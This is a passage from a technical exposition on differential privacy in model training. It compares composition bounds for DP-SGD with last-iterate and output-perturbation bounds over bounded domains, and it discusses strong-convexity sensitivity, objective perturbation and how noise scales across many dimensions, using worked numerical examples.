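Replacing one record moves the average step by up to s, so the final weights of the two runs are Gaussians with means up to Ts apart and variance Tσ². The formula for two Gaussians gives a privacy loss of

α(Ts)²/(2Tσ²) = αTs²/(2σ²),

which is exactly the composition total. Steinke and colleagues point out why the values agree: the last iterate reveals the sum of all the noisy gradients, and that sum is what the attacker would have computed from the transcript.

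With random batches, the final weights in the linear case depend on how many times the trainer drew the record, but not on when. The attacker has to detect about qT contributions against noise that has grown to √T times its one-step size. Under add-or-remove adjacency, the signal is roughly q√T/z standard deviations, which still has no upper limit as T grows.

An analysis that looks only at the last iterate can therefore diverge as well. Altschuler and Talwar restate a 2018 result of this kind, based on *amplification by iteration*, which is the reduction in leakage about early steps caused by the noise of later ones. For full-batch steps that never push two runs further apart, the result bounds the loss by

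(α/2) · Σ aₜ²/σ²,

where the numbers aₜ divide the total shift Ts among the T steps. The most even division, aₜ = s, makes this sum as small as possible, and it gives the composition total again. The result could not have been any smaller, since it also covers linear losses on an unbounded domain.

A linear loss, however, has no minimum, so the distance between the two runs can grow without limit. After 10,000 steps of the five-record example, their means would be 800 apart, with a standard deviation of 100. But Chien and Li's domain has a diameter of 1, so the two runs can never be more than 1 apart there, and the calculation that produced the growth no longer applies.

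That does not yet prove that the loss stops growing. Two runs that end a distance of 1 apart would be easy to distinguish if there were hardly any noise, so a proof also has to show that the noise hides the remaining distance. But it does show that composition leaves out something relevant, the size of the domain. Altschuler and Talwar explain that earlier analyses treated projection as post-processing, and so could prove only that a smaller domain does no harm. *Shifted Interpolation for Differential Privacy* (2024) shows that this omission, not careless accounting, causes the growth. It plots the composition bound in the exact Gaussian framework for convex losses on a bounded domain, and the guarantee still clearly weakens as the number of steps increases. A bound that uses the domain stays reasonable for most of the settings plotted.

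Confinement is not the only thing that can keep two runs together. Suppose the trainer adds a regulariser, a penalty on large weights, that shrinks the weights by 10% at every step before the gradients and noise come in. The penalty doesn't depend on the data, so there is no need to clip it. Keep the losses linear and the domain unbounded. A shift made k steps ago has now shrunk to 0.9^k of its size, so the distance between the means approaches

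s(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10s

instead of growing like Ts. Old noise shrinks in the same way, and the variance approaches σ²/0.19. The privacy loss of the last iterate then levels off at

α(10s)² · 0.19/(2σ²) = 19 · αs²/(2σ²),

the composition total for 19 steps, even if the run lasts a million. Altschuler and Talwar describe movements from far enough in the past as effectively "erased" when each step contracts distances like this. An attacker with the transcript would see every shift before it faded, and the full composition total would apply.

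Composition therefore overstates the leakage of a last iterate when the earlier weights are hidden and confinement or contraction keeps the two runs close together. Hiding the weights is not enough by itself, and a bounded domain need not help if the developer publishes the transcript. *High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares* (Lin, Kolaczyk and colleagues, 2025) lists later work that proves convergent bounds for strongly convex, convex and some non-convex losses, all of it for hidden earlier weights.

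### Smaller steps and convergent sums

Reducing the step size might seem an easy way to slow the growth, since s = 2ηC/n is proportional to η. It works only if the noise stays the same, and in most implementations η multiplies the noise as well, so that σ = zηC/n with full batches. The ratio that determines the loss is then

s/σ = 2/z,

and the step size has cancelled. The clipping norm and the number of records have cancelled too. The noise multiplier in the five-record example is 25, and the loss per step is 2α/z² = 0.0032α whatever the step size. Halving η can even make matters worse, because the weights may need twice as many steps to cover the same distance, and that doubles the total.

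If the trainer halves η but keeps σ at 1, the privacy loss per step falls to 0.0008α. This is the same as doubling the noise multiplier to 50, so the loss falls because there is more noise relative to the gradients.

Decaying the step sizes towards zero doesn't reduce the privacy loss either if the attacker sees the transcript. Even if the steps shrink fast enough for the weights to converge, the attacker can divide each change in the weights by its step size and recover the unscaled noisy gradient.

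When the settings vary from step to step, with shift sₜ and noise σₜ at step t, the total for full batches is

(α/2) · Σ (sₜ/σₜ)².

The total has an upper limit only if the sum of the squared ratios is finite. A ratio that falls like 1/√t falls slightly too slowly, because the sum still grows like the logarithm of T. If the ratio falls like 1/t, the sum converges to about 1.64 times its first term, and the loss in the five-record example would never exceed 0.0053α, even if the transcript were released.

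The drawback is that the model learns almost nothing in later steps. All the records together can move the weights by at most ηC in one step, which is n/2 times one record's shift. If one record's shift vanishes relative to the noise, the combined shift eventually does too. A large dataset delays this, but by step 1,000 the noise multiplier in the example would have risen from 25 to 25,000.

The sum can also stay finite because most of its terms are zero. Lin and colleagues study a version of noisy gradient descent that processes each record once, in batches of one. Replacing a record then changes only one update, and every other update is still the same function of the current weights. With the clipping and noise of the five-record example, that update could shift the weights by 0.4 and would have a loss of 0.08α, the same as 25 full-batch steps. The loss for that record stays at 0.08α however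 many new records follow, but a second pass through the same data would add another 0.08α.

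## Output perturbation over a bounded domain, and when its bound is smaller

A bounded domain limits privacy loss even if nothing is known about the training algorithm. Suppose a trainer runs any algorithm at all, ends with weights w in a convex set of diameter D, and publishes w plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Replacing one record can change w into some other point w′. But w′ lies in the same set, so the two points are at most D apart, and the formula for two Gaussians gives a privacy loss of at most

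αD²/(2σ²).

This is a form of output perturbation, in which the trainer adds noise to a finished result in proportion to its sensitivity. Here the diameter D serves as the sensitivity.

The formula for two Gaussians assumes fixed centres, but training usually ends at a random point. Let w and w′ be the random endpoints of the runs on X and X′, and suppose an attacker learns both points as well as the noisy output. For every pair (w, w′), the two possible output distributions are Gaussians with centres at most D apart, so the average α-th power of their likelihood ratio stays below the same limit, and so does the average over all pairs. A real attacker learns only the noisy output, so by post-processing the privacy loss is no higher. Altschuler and Talwar use the general form of this fact, which is that the divergence between two mixtures is at most the largest divergence between their matched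 components.

The bound does not depend on the number of steps, the number of records, the step size or the loss function, and it holds without clipping. It holds even if the algorithm ignores all but one patient's record and encodes that record as a point in the domain. In that case the bound is exact, because two suitable records would put w at opposite ends of the domain. A smaller bound than αD²/(2σ²) therefore requires some further fact about how the algorithm treats its data.

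The formula doesn't include the number of weights either, but D can depend on it. If each of a million weights may vary within an interval of length 0.02, the domain is a cube, and D is its diagonal, 0.02 × √1,000,000 = 20.

The bound also has an (ε, δ) version. *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge* relies on an earlier theorem about Gaussian noise on a set of diameter D. For a given ε, adding the noise multiplies the δ between any two distributions on the set by at most a fixed factor. This factor equals the exact δ for two Gaussians whose centres are D/σ standard deviations apart. Because δ is at most 1 before the noise is added, the factor is itself a valid δ for the noisy release. In the five-record example, where D and σ are both 1, this gives ε = 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵, compared with 5.3 from converting the Rényi loss of 0.5α.

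### When the noise comes from the last training step

DP-SGD already adds noise at its last step, and the trainer normally publishes w_T without adding more. When Chien and Li compare methods, they use the σ of that last step in the formula αD²/(2σ²). They plot the result as a flat line beside their own bounds for DP-SGD, with the same noise variance for every line.

This is slightly wrong because of the order of operations. Projection at the end of step T − 1 leaves the two runs at most D apart, but the last step moves each run along its gradient before adding noise. The noise therefore has to mask the distance between the runs after the gradient step, which can be more than D.

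Write w and w′ for the weights of the two runs before the last step, and ḡ and ḡ′ for their averages of clipped gradients. Each average has length at most C, because every gradient in it does. Just before the noise, the distance between the runs is

‖(w − ηḡ) − (w′ − ηḡ′)‖ ≤ ‖w − w′‖ + η‖ḡ‖ + η‖ḡ′‖ ≤ D + 2ηC.

The final projection is post-processing, so the privacy loss of the last iterate is at most

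α(D + 2ηC)²/(2σ²).

This holds for any loss function and any batch size. The replaced record needs no extra term, because the limit of C on each average applies whatever records went into it. The distance D + 2ηC is also attainable. For example, if the loss is lower at both ends of the domain than in the middle, one run can be at the left end and take a gradient step further left while the other is at the right end and steps further right.

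The uncorrected formula can give a value below the true privacy loss. For example, suppose a model has a single weight confined to the interval from −½ to ½, and trains on one record for one step from 0, with ηC = 1 and σ = 0.1. The record pushes the weight to −1 under X and to +1 under X′. After noise and projection, the run on X ends at −½ almost every time. The run on X′ ends there only if the noise moves the weight back by at least 1.5, which is 15 standard deviations and has a probability of about e^(−116). The privacy loss at order 2 is therefore about 116, while αD²/(2σ²) is only 100. The step in this example is as long as the whole domain. With steps a hundredth as long, the correction adds only about 4% to the bound.

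A trainer who knows more about the loss can use a smaller correction. Suppose first that the loss is smooth, so that one record's gradients at two points differ by at most L times the distance between the points. Clipping can't increase this difference. With full batches, the gradients of the records that both runs share therefore push the runs apart by at most ηLD, and the replaced record adds the one-step shift s = 2ηC/n. The total is (1 + ηL)D + s, and Chien and Li use the smaller of this and D + 2ηC.

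For convex losses the term ηLD disappears as well, provided that the step size is at most 2/L and no gradient is longer than C to begin with. Let g be the difference between the gradients of the same full-batch loss at w and w′. A standard inequality for smooth convex functions states that g · (w − w′) ≥ ‖g‖²/L. One step on the same data therefore changes the squared distance to

‖(w − w′) − ηg‖² = ‖w − w′‖² − 2η g · (w − w′) + η²‖g‖²
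≤ ‖w − w′‖² − η(2/L − η)‖g‖².

When η ≤ 2/L, the last term can only reduce the distance, so a step on identical data never moves the runs farther apart. Only the replaced record can increase the distance, which is at most D + s before the noise is added.

The condition on gradient length ensures that clipping never changes a gradient. Without it the argument fails, because clipped gradients of a convex loss need not be the gradients of any convex loss. For this reason, *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge* does not assume convexity. Its bound for projected DP-SGD depends on the step size and clipping norm as well as on D and σ, and with full batches the bound is the δ of the last noisy step.

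For the five-record example, with L = 1, these are the possible values.

| What the noise has to hide | Largest distance | Privacy loss |
|---|---|---|
| A finished result, with noise added separately | D = 1 | 0.5α |
| DP-SGD's last step, convex loss | D + s = 1.08 | 0.583α |
| DP-SGD's last step, smooth loss | (1 + ηL)D + s = 1.18 | 0.696α |
| DP-SGD's last step, any loss | D + 2ηC = 1.4 | 0.98α |

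At δ = 10⁻⁵, the exact conversion gives ε = 4.4 for the separate release, 4.8 for the last step with a convex loss and 6.5 for the last step with any loss.

A last-step bound of this kind also appears in Kong and Ribero (2025), in *Privacy of the last iterate in cyclically-traversed DP-SGD on nonconvex composite losses*. They study runs that go through the batches in a fixed order, and their bound is

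α(κD + 2ηC/b)²/(2σ²),

where κ is 1 for convex losses and grows as the loss becomes less convex. The second term has b in place of n because the last batch may contain the replaced record. Chien and Li object that this is always worse than αD²/(2σ²). The comparison is unfair, since αD²/(2σ²) covers a separate release and Kong and Ribero's bound covers the training run itself. Compared with α(D + 2ηC)²/(2σ²), which covers the same run, their bound is smaller when batches are large and the loss is nearly convex. It does have a loose end. The theorem allows clipping, but the largest expansion that the paper proves for a clipped step is √2 times κ. Where clipping is active, D + 2ηC is the safer choice.

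Each of these bounds covers only one published set of weights. If a trainer publishes ten checkpoints and adds fresh noise to each, the ten privacy losses add up to 10αD²/(2σ²).

### Where the bounds cross

With full batches, composition gives Tαs²/(2σ²). Setting this equal to αD²/(2σ²) gives the crossover

T* = (D/s)² = (nD/(2ηC))².

The composition bound is smaller until T* steps, after which the diameter bound is smaller. In the five-record example, D/s is 12.5, so T* is 156.25. Each step adds 0.0032α to the composition bound.

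| Steps T | Composition | Diameter bound | Composition ÷ diameter bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.032α | 0.5α | 0.06 |
| 50 | 0.16α | 0.5α | 0.32 |
| 157 | 0.502α | 0.5α | 1.005 |
| 1,000 | 3.2α | 0.5α | 6.4 |

The third column applies to a separate release. If the only noise is DP-SGD's own, the crossover comes later, after 182 steps for a convex loss and 306 for an arbitrary one. At 157 steps, composition still gives the smaller bound for such a run.

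The composition bound reaches the output perturbation bound after (D/s)² steps because composition counts the noise from every step. If one replaced record drove the two runs apart as fast as possible, they would reach opposite ends of the domain after D/s steps, or about 13 in the example. The composition bound after T steps, Tαs²/(2σ²), equals the loss from a single shift of s√T hidden by one draw of noise. That shift grows more slowly than sT and reaches D after (D/s)² steps. Altschuler and Talwar's bound for convex losses, which is eventually smaller than both the composition and output perturbation bounds, stops rising after a number of steps proportional to D/s.

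T* doesn't depend on the order α or the noise σ. Extra noise reduces both bounds by the same factor, so it can't change which one is smaller. The other parameters are all squared in T*, so doubling the number of records, which halves the one-step shift, quadruples T*. The composition bound improves with more data but the diameter bound doesn't, even though one record should matter less in a larger dataset. Chien and Li criticize Kong and Ribero's bound for not falling to zero as the dataset grows, and the same criticism applies equally to αD²/(2σ²).

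Doubling the diameter also quadruples T*, because it quadruples the diameter bound and leaves the composition bound unchanged. Doubling the step size or the clipping norm quadruples the composition bound, which cuts T* to a quarter. Smaller steps therefore favour composition, even if the trainer takes more of them to compensate. Halving the step size quadruples T*, so a run with twice as many steps ends at half its former fraction of T*.

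The batch size drops out too, at least approximately. When the noise is large, the earlier approximation for random batches, with q = b/n and a shift of 2ηC/b, gives a loss per step of about

αq²(2ηC/b)²/(2σ²) = αs²/(2σ²),

the same as for a full batch with the same noise on the weights. With less noise, the higher terms that this approximation drops make composition more expensive, and the crossover comes somewhat earlier.

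The diameter bound can be smaller than the composition bound and still be large. The two bounds cross at αD²/(2σ²), which is modest only if σ is comparable to D, meaning that the noise in every coordinate is about as large as the whole domain. For example, with 100 records, η = 0.5, C = 1 and D = 1, the one-step shift is 0.01, so the diameter bound becomes the smaller one after 10,000 full-batch steps, which a small model could complete quickly. But if σ = 0.01, both bounds are then 5,000α, which is too large to guarantee anything useful.

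### A run of realistic size

Suppose a model is trained on 50,000 records, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, with batches of 1,000, a clipping norm of 1 and a step size of 0.5. The noise multiplier is 1, so the noise added to each weight at each step has standard deviation σ = ηC/b = 0.0005. Training lasts 2,500 steps, or 50 passes through the data, and the trainer projects the weights onto a ball of diameter 10.

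The composition bound here assumes Poisson batches and add-or-remove adjacency, so q = 0.02 and z = 1. The noise multiplier is too low for the closed formula, but the exact sum still applies. It gives a total loss over the run of roughly α at small orders (0.86α at order 2, 0.96α at order 4 and 1.15α at order 6). Near order 8 the loss rises steeply, as it did for VaultGemma. With δ = 10⁻⁵, the total converts to an ε of about 7.7. If adjacency instead means replacing a record, with the same Poisson sampling, the loss at order 2 is a little over 2α.

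The diameter bound is

αD²/(2σ²) = α × 100/(2 × 0.00000025) = 200,000,000α.

The correction for DP-SGD's last step raises the bound to 242 million α. With or without it, the two ends of the domain are 20,000 standard deviations apart, so the noise is too small to hide which end a run has reached. Converting to (ε, δ) gives an ε of about 200 million.

With s = 0.00002, the crossover formula gives (10/0.00002)² = 2.5 × 10¹¹ steps. This uses the full-batch approximation and replacement adjacency. Dividing the diameter bound by the exact privacy loss per step at order 2, under add-or-remove adjacency, gives 5.8 × 10¹¹. The choice of convention hardly matters for a run of 2,500 steps. Even by the smaller figure, training at a thousand steps per second would have to continue for about eight years before the diameter bound became the smaller one.

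Shrinking the domain enough to make output perturbation's bound competitive would leave too little room for training. For the crossover to fall at 2,500 steps, the diameter D would have to be s√T = 0.001. A single gradient step can move the weights by up to 0.5, and projection would undo nearly all of a step that large. D has to be large enough for everything the model learns from 50,000 records together, while composition only accounts for what one record can change.

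### Sensitivities that shrink with the dataset

Output perturbation is older than DP-SGD, and its early uses in machine learning didn't rely on the domain's diameter. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate, 2011) applied it to linear classifiers such as logistic regression. The sensitivity of the trained classifier is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples.

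Chaudhuri and colleagues explain that the objective must meet some condition, because a classifier may depend on only a few training records near its decision boundary, and changing one of them can change the classifier completely. They therefore add a regulariser that makes the objective m-strongly convex. Such an objective curves upwards in every direction at least as steeply as (m/2)‖w‖², so a small change in its slope can't move its minimum far.

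For the proof, let F be the objective on X, with its minimum at w, and F′ the objective on X′, with its minimum at w′. Strong convexity implies

(∇F(w) − ∇F(w′)) · (w − w′) ≥ m‖w − w′‖².

The gradient of F is zero at w, and the gradient of F′ is zero at w′. So ∇F(w′) equals the difference between the gradients of the two objectives at w′, which comes entirely from the replaced record and has length at most 2C/n. The left side is then at most (2C/n)‖w − w′‖, and dividing by m‖w − w′‖ gives

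‖w − w′‖ ≤ 2C/(nm).

If the regulariser is (m/2)‖w‖², its gradient at the minimum has norm m‖w‖ and must cancel the average gradient of the losses, whose norm is at most C. Every possible minimum therefore lies in a ball of radius C/m, whose diameter is 2C/m. The sensitivity is this diameter divided by n. The privacy loss depends on the square of the sensitivity, so knowing that the algorithm finds the minimum of a strongly convex objective reduces the bound by a factor of n² compared with using the diameter alone.

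The sensitivity bound assumes that the optimiser finds the exact minimum. Real optimisers stop a little short of it, and the remaining distance can depend on the data. If the objective is within γ of its lowest value, the weights can still be √(2γ/m) from the minimum, and two runs can err in opposite directions. Suppose n = 50,000, C = 1 and m = 0.2, which makes the sensitivity 0.0002. To keep the optimisation error from more than doubling it, γ has to be at most a billionth. *Optimal Rates for Pure ε-Differentially Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Heavy Tails* (2026) also works with approximate minima. It starts from the same sensitivity for exact minima and uses output perturbation to narrow down the region of possible weights.

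Wu, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Bolt-on Differential Privacy for Scalable Stochastic Gradient Descent-based Analytics*, avoided the problem by bounding the sensitivity of gradient descent's output, wherever it stops. Their algorithm runs ordinary SGD and adds noise only once, at the end. It shuffles the records and goes through them in that order, so each pass uses the replaced record exactly once. Both runs can share the same shuffle, and a bound that holds for every shuffle also holds for a random one, by the same mixture argument as for the diameter bound.

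For smooth convex losses with η ≤ 2/L, steps on identical data never push the runs apart. Only the steps that use the replaced record do, each by at most 2ηC/b. After k passes the sensitivity is at most

2kηC/b.

Since k passes take T = kn/b steps, this equals sT, the same as for T full-batch steps. Wu and colleagues point out that the result also holds with projection, so on a bounded domain the sensitivity is at most min(sT, D).

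Strong convexity goes further, because each step now pulls the two runs together. With full batches and η ≤ 1/L, a step on the same data multiplies the distance between them by at most 1 − ηm, and the shifts add up to no more than

s(1 + (1 − ηm) + (1 − ηm)² + …) = s/(ηm) = 2C/(nm).

This is the same value as Chaudhuri and colleagues', but it holds after any number of steps, even if training hasn't reached the minimum. Wu and colleagues prove the same limit for small batches when the step size decreases over time. Extra passes require no more noise in the strongly convex case, whereas in the convex case each one raises the sensitivity and so requires more.

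These results give a different privacy bound for the run with 50,000 records if the trainer runs gradient descent without noise and adds noise only once, at the end, with the same σ = 0.0005. The regulariser with m = 0.2 confines the minimum to a ball of diameter 10, so all three rows of the table describe weights in the same domain.

| Assumption about the loss | Sensitivity | Privacy loss |
|---|---|---|
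| None | D = 10 | 200,000,000α |
| Smooth and convex | sT = 0.05 | 5,000α |
| Smooth and 0.2-strongly convex | 2C/(nm) = 0.0002 | 0.08α |

The last value is about a tenth of what composition gives for DP-SGD with the same σ at every step. It holds only with full batches or the decreasing step sizes of Wu and colleagues. If the trainer keeps the step size at 0.5 and uses batches of 1,000, the final batch may contain the replaced record and move the weights by 0.001, with no later steps to shrink the difference. The privacy loss is then about 2α.

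At equal σ, the middle row never gives a smaller bound than composition, because its sensitivity of sT gives a loss of αT²s²/(2σ²), which is T times the composition total. The middle row's bound is smaller than the diameter bound only while T is below D/s, and composition is smaller than the diameter bound until T reaches (D/s)². Comparing at equal σ favours composition in one respect, though, because DP-SGD adds noise T times and output perturbation adds it once. Over a long run, the repeated noise can do more damage to the model.

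Wu and colleagues tested output perturbation on real data in Bismarck, a system that trains models inside a database. They compared it with two algorithms that add noise at every step, one of them by Bassily and colleagues. At equal privacy guarantees, output perturbation gave substantially better test accuracy, up to four times as high. It also needed almost no changes to the existing code, because the training procedure stays the same. Bassily and colleagues relied on strong composition, the accounting of the time, so some of the advantage may have come from a loose bound on their algorithm's privacy loss. Wu and colleagues also limit their theoretical claim to a constant number of passes. With as many passes as there are records, the guarantee of Bassily and colleagues scales better with the size of the dataset.

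Chaudhuri and colleagues also proposed *objective perturbation*, which adds a random linear term to the objective and then minimises the result. The strength of this noise doesn't depend on the sensitivity of the minimum, which can be high. Objective perturbation did better than output perturbation for most problems in their theory, and generally in their experiments on two standard datasets. However, it requires stronger conditions on the loss, including a limit on its second derivative.

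None of these smaller sensitivities is available for an ordinary neural network, whose loss isn't convex. A gradient step on identical data can then push two runs apart, by a factor of up to 1 + ηL for a smooth loss. In the five-record example that factor is 1.1, and the limit on the distance after T full-batch steps becomes

s(1.1^T − 1)/0.1.

It exceeds the diameter of 1 at the ninth step, compared with the thirteenth for a convex loss. From then on, this argument gives no sensitivity bound smaller than the diameter.

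## How much noise each bound demands, and what it does to the model

A developer normally fixes a privacy target first and then works out how much noise the training needs. Suppose the target is a privacy loss of at most ε at some order α. Setting the full-batch composition total Tαs²/(2σ²) equal to ε and solving for σ gives

σ = s√(αT/(2ε)).

The diameter bound αD²/(2σ²) gives

σ = D√(α/(2ε)).

Since s = 2ηC/n, the composition noise grows with √T and is inversely proportional to the number of records, n. The diameter noise doesn't depend on T or n. The following example uses the earlier run's clipping norm of 1, step size of 0.5 and domain of diameter 10, but with full batches. The target is a loss of 1 at order 10, which converts to an ε of about 2.3 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

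| Records | Steps | σ from composition | σ from the diameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 2,500 | 0.0022 | 22.4 |
| 50,000 | 250,000 | 0.022 | 22.4 |
| 5,000,000 | 2,500 | 0.000022 | 22.4 |

The last column is for noise added to a finished result. If the noise comes from DP-SGD's last step instead, the correction for that step raises the value in that column to 24.6.

### Noise in many dimensions

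These values describe the noise on a single weight. A noise vector with d independent coordinates has an average squared length of dσ², so its length is close to σ√d when d is large. For the diameter bound this is

D√(αd/(2ε)),

which exceeds the diameter of the whole domain by a factor of √(αd/(2ε)). With the target above, the factor is 22 for a model with 100 weights and about 2,200 for a model with a million. To bring the noise down to the length D, the developer of the larger model would have to accept an ε of αd/2, or 5 million at order 10.

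If the domain is a ball of radius 5 and the model has a million weights, the noise has a length of about 22,400. Projecting the noisy weights back onto the ball divides both the trained weights and the noise by about 4,500. The result is a point on the ball's surface in an almost uniformly random direction, and the trained weights contribute at most about 0.001 to its length of 5.

The length of the noise vector can exaggerate the damage, however. In a linear model, the prediction for a record is the inner product of the weights with the record's features. If the feature vector has length 1, the noise changes the prediction by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation σ, however many weights there are. Noise orthogonal to every record's features doesn't affect the fit. *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (Watkins and Arora, 2026) cites a 2021 result by Song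 and others that uses this fact for generalised linear models, such as logistic regression, without a bounded domain. The error grows with the square root of the rank of the feature matrix, which is at most n, instead of with √d. But the diameter noise is too large even by this measure, because it changes each prediction by about 22, while no weights in the ball can produce a prediction above 5.

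Composition noise also spreads over every coordinate. With a million weights, one step's noise has a length of 2.2, while the gradient moves the weights by at most 0.5. DP-SGD can still learn because the noise points in a new direction at every step and the gradients tend to agree. If the loss has no curvature to pull the weights back, the noise of T steps accumulates to a length of

σ√(dT) = sT√(αd/(2ε)),

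or 112 in this example. The accumulated noise changes a single prediction by only about 0.11. The formula is the same as for output perturbation with a sensitivity of sT, so without curvature it makes no difference whether the trainer adds the noise in 2,500 small portions or all at once.

### After training, at every step, or in the objective

The comparison changes if the objective has the same curvature, m = 0.2, in every direction. Old noise then fades by 10% at every step, as with the regulariser in the earlier example, and the standard deviation of the accumulated noise in each coordinate levels off at σ/√0.19, or 0.0051. A trainer who adds noise once, after training, can use the sensitivity 2C/(nm) = 0.0002 and needs a standard deviation of 0.00045, about an eleventh of the accumulated level.

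The difference comes from the accounting, because composition counts all 2,500 steps, although with this much contraction the last iterate leaks only as much as 19 steps would. A developer who could use that smaller value would get the same 0.00045 with noise added at every step.

A third method, objective perturbation, which Chaudhuri and colleagues proposed, adds a random term z · w to the objective F(w), where z is a single Gaussian vector. At the minimum, ∇F(w) + z = 0, so an attacker who has the weights and a candidate dataset can compute the z that would have produced those weights. Replacing one record changes ∇F by at most 2C/n, so the values of z for two adjacent datasets differ by at most 2C/n. One part of the privacy loss comes from the ratio of the Gaussian densities at these two values, and the other comes from the map from z to w, which scales volume by slightly different amounts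 under the two datasets.

Like the first sensitivity bound for output perturbation, this argument requires the exact minimum. Earlier methods made up for an inexact minimum by adding more noise at the end. Watkins and Arora prove a guarantee for ordinary gradient descent that stops after a fixed number of steps, with z as the only noise. They show that after enough steps the map from z to the final weights is invertible on a large ball, and they add to δ the small probability that z falls outside that ball. The correction for stopping early shrinks geometrically with the number of steps.

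The result covers regularised generalised linear models with smooth second derivatives, trained without projection. The starting point must not depend on the noise z. Watkins and Arora construct a case in which training starts from a multiple of z and the noise cancels exactly, so the published weights are a fixed function of the data and provide no privacy.

The worked example is a logistic regression with a million records, 10,000 weights, m = 0.01 and gradients of length at most 1. Each coordinate of z has a standard deviation of 0.00001. After 1,500 full-batch steps, the weights satisfy ε = 1 with δ = 5.2 × 10⁻⁸. On average, the noise raises the training objective by at most 0.00005. The excess loss on new data is guaranteed to be at most 0.059, and nearly all of that bound comes from sampling error. For comparison, a model with all its weights at zero has a loss of 0.69.

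Output perturbation with similar privacy would add noise of 0.001 to every weight, five times the sensitivity of 0.0002. That could raise the objective by up to 0.0013, 26 times as much as with objective perturbation. Objective perturbation raises it less because it moves the weights by z divided by the curvature, so they move far only where the objective is nearly flat.

### How many steps to take

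Under composition, each extra step reduces the optimisation error but increases the noise that every step needs. For a convex loss, a short calculation shows where the balance lies. Assume that no record's gradient is longer than C, so that clipping changes nothing, and that the domain contains the minimum w*. Averaged over the noise, one full-batch step satisfies

E‖wₜ₊₁ − w*‖² ≤ ‖wₜ − w*‖² − 2η(F(wₜ) − F(w*)) + η²C² + dσ².

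Projection can only bring the weights closer to w*, so it preserves the inequality. The starting point is at most D from w*. Adding up T steps and dividing by 2ηT therefore limits the average gap between the loss and its minimum to

D²/(2ηT) + ηC²/2 + dσ²/(2η).

With the composition value of σ, the last term becomes ηC²αdT/(n²ε), which grows with T. For a fixed step size, the best number of steps is

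T = (nD/(ηC)) · √(ε/(2αd)).

In the example with 50,000 records, this is about 7,100 steps for a model with 1,000 weights and only 220 for one with a million.

A trainer can also reduce the step size as T grows. The best choice of η gives an error of

DC√(1/T + 2αd/(n²ε)).

Extra steps then do no harm, but they help little once T passes n²ε/(2αd). The error never falls below (DC/n)√(2αd/ε), which is 0.028 for the model with 1,000 weights. If the trainer uses the diameter noise at every step, the same calculation gives a lower limit of DC√(αd/(2ε)). More data doesn't reduce this limit, and it exceeds DC, the most the loss can vary across the domain, whenever αd is greater than 2ε.

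In (ε, δ) terms, the composition limit is of order √d/(nε), up to a factor that depends on δ. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta proved in 2014 that no private algorithm can guarantee a lower order for every convex loss on a bounded domain. For strongly convex losses, the lowest possible order is d/(n²ε²). Watkins and Arora also give the optimal order for the error on new data, 1/√n + √d/(nε). The first term is present even without privacy, so privacy adds little error when d is well below nε².

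DP-SGD reaches these rates after n² steps of one record each, or a trillion gradient evaluations for a million records. The logistic regression above used 1.5 billion. Watkins and Arora note that, for sufficiently smooth losses, a 2020 method by Feldman and others already achieves the optimal error on new data with a number of evaluations at most proportional to n.

For least squares, Lin and colleagues replace such bounds with an exact curve for the error at every step of a single pass through the data, when the numbers of records and weights are both large. This curve is the sum of the error that noiseless training would not yet have removed, the effect of random sampling, and the effect of the privacy noise. If the curvature is the same in every direction and there is no regulariser, the direct contribution of the privacy noise in their formula levels off at dσ²/(4η).

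Their simulations with 1,000 weights and 1,500 records follow the calculated curve. The error falls and then flattens, at a higher level when there is more noise. If a trainer makes repeated passes and uses composition, steps taken after the error flattens make the final error worse, because they raise the σ required for the entire run.

Lin and colleagues also compared clipping norms of 3, 5 and 7. High norms had little effect on the error but increased the privacy loss, while low norms could worsen the error. The error curve is based on a proof, but the privacy curve for training without clipping depends on an unproven conjecture that the weights have nearly the same distribution as a simpler Gaussian process. The plotted privacy curve also uses the worst pairs of records found in the data, so it doesn't cover every record that differential privacy would have to protect.

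### A minimum for the noise multiplier

Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, ask how small the noise multiplier z can be before the guarantee becomes weak. They study one pass through shuffled data in M steps. The attacker sees every update and knows the gradients of all records but one. Subtracting the known gradients leaves M noisy measurements. If the unknown record is absent, the measurements are pure noise. If it is present, one of them is shifted by 1/z standard deviations, but the attacker doesn't know which one.

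The largest of M pure-noise measurements is usually a little below √(2 ln M) standard deviations, so a shift of that size stands out. Suppose the attacker guesses that the record is present whenever the largest measurement exceeds 1/z. They then miss a worst-case record at most half the time. If z is no more than

1/√(2 ln M),

the rate of false alarms is at most 1/√(4π ln M). For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 in batches of 128, M is 390, the threshold for z is 0.29 and the false-alarm rate is at most 12%. The threshold falls very slowly as M grows, and is still 0.17 after 23 million steps. It also applies to Poisson sampling, where the attacker's guaranteed advantage is about a third smaller.

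Ertan and van Dijk then trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with z set to the threshold. The table shows test accuracy after 25 passes with shuffled batches. Its third column gives the noise on each weight as a fraction of ηC, the longest possible gradient step.

| Batch size | z | σ/(ηC) | Accuracy without noise or clipping | Accuracy with DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.29 | 0.0023 | 82.2% | 43.4% |
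| 512 | 0.33 | 0.00064 | 79.5% | 61.9% |
| 4,096 | 0.45 | 0.00011 | 54.5% | 48.3% |

Larger batches leave less noise on the weights, and accuracy falls less. But they also mean fewer steps in 25 passes, which lowers accuracy even without noise. The privacy guarantee at these settings is very weak. With batches of 128, ε is at least 19.5 after one pass and at least 219 after 25.

Ertan and van Dijk's theorem concerns only noise and distinguishability, so it doesn't establish their conclusion that DP-SGD can't combine strong privacy with high accuracy against this attacker. The accuracy results come from runs that used the best optimiser settings for training *without* noise, and better settings make a large difference. The 2022 work that Modi and colleagues cite passed 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ε of about 8. VaultGemma's noise multiplier of 0.614 was nearly three times the threshold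 for its number of steps per pass. The theorem rules out a meaningful guarantee with very little noise, but only when the attacker sees every update. It doesn't determine how much noise a developer needs when the earlier weights stay hidden.

### How large to make the domain

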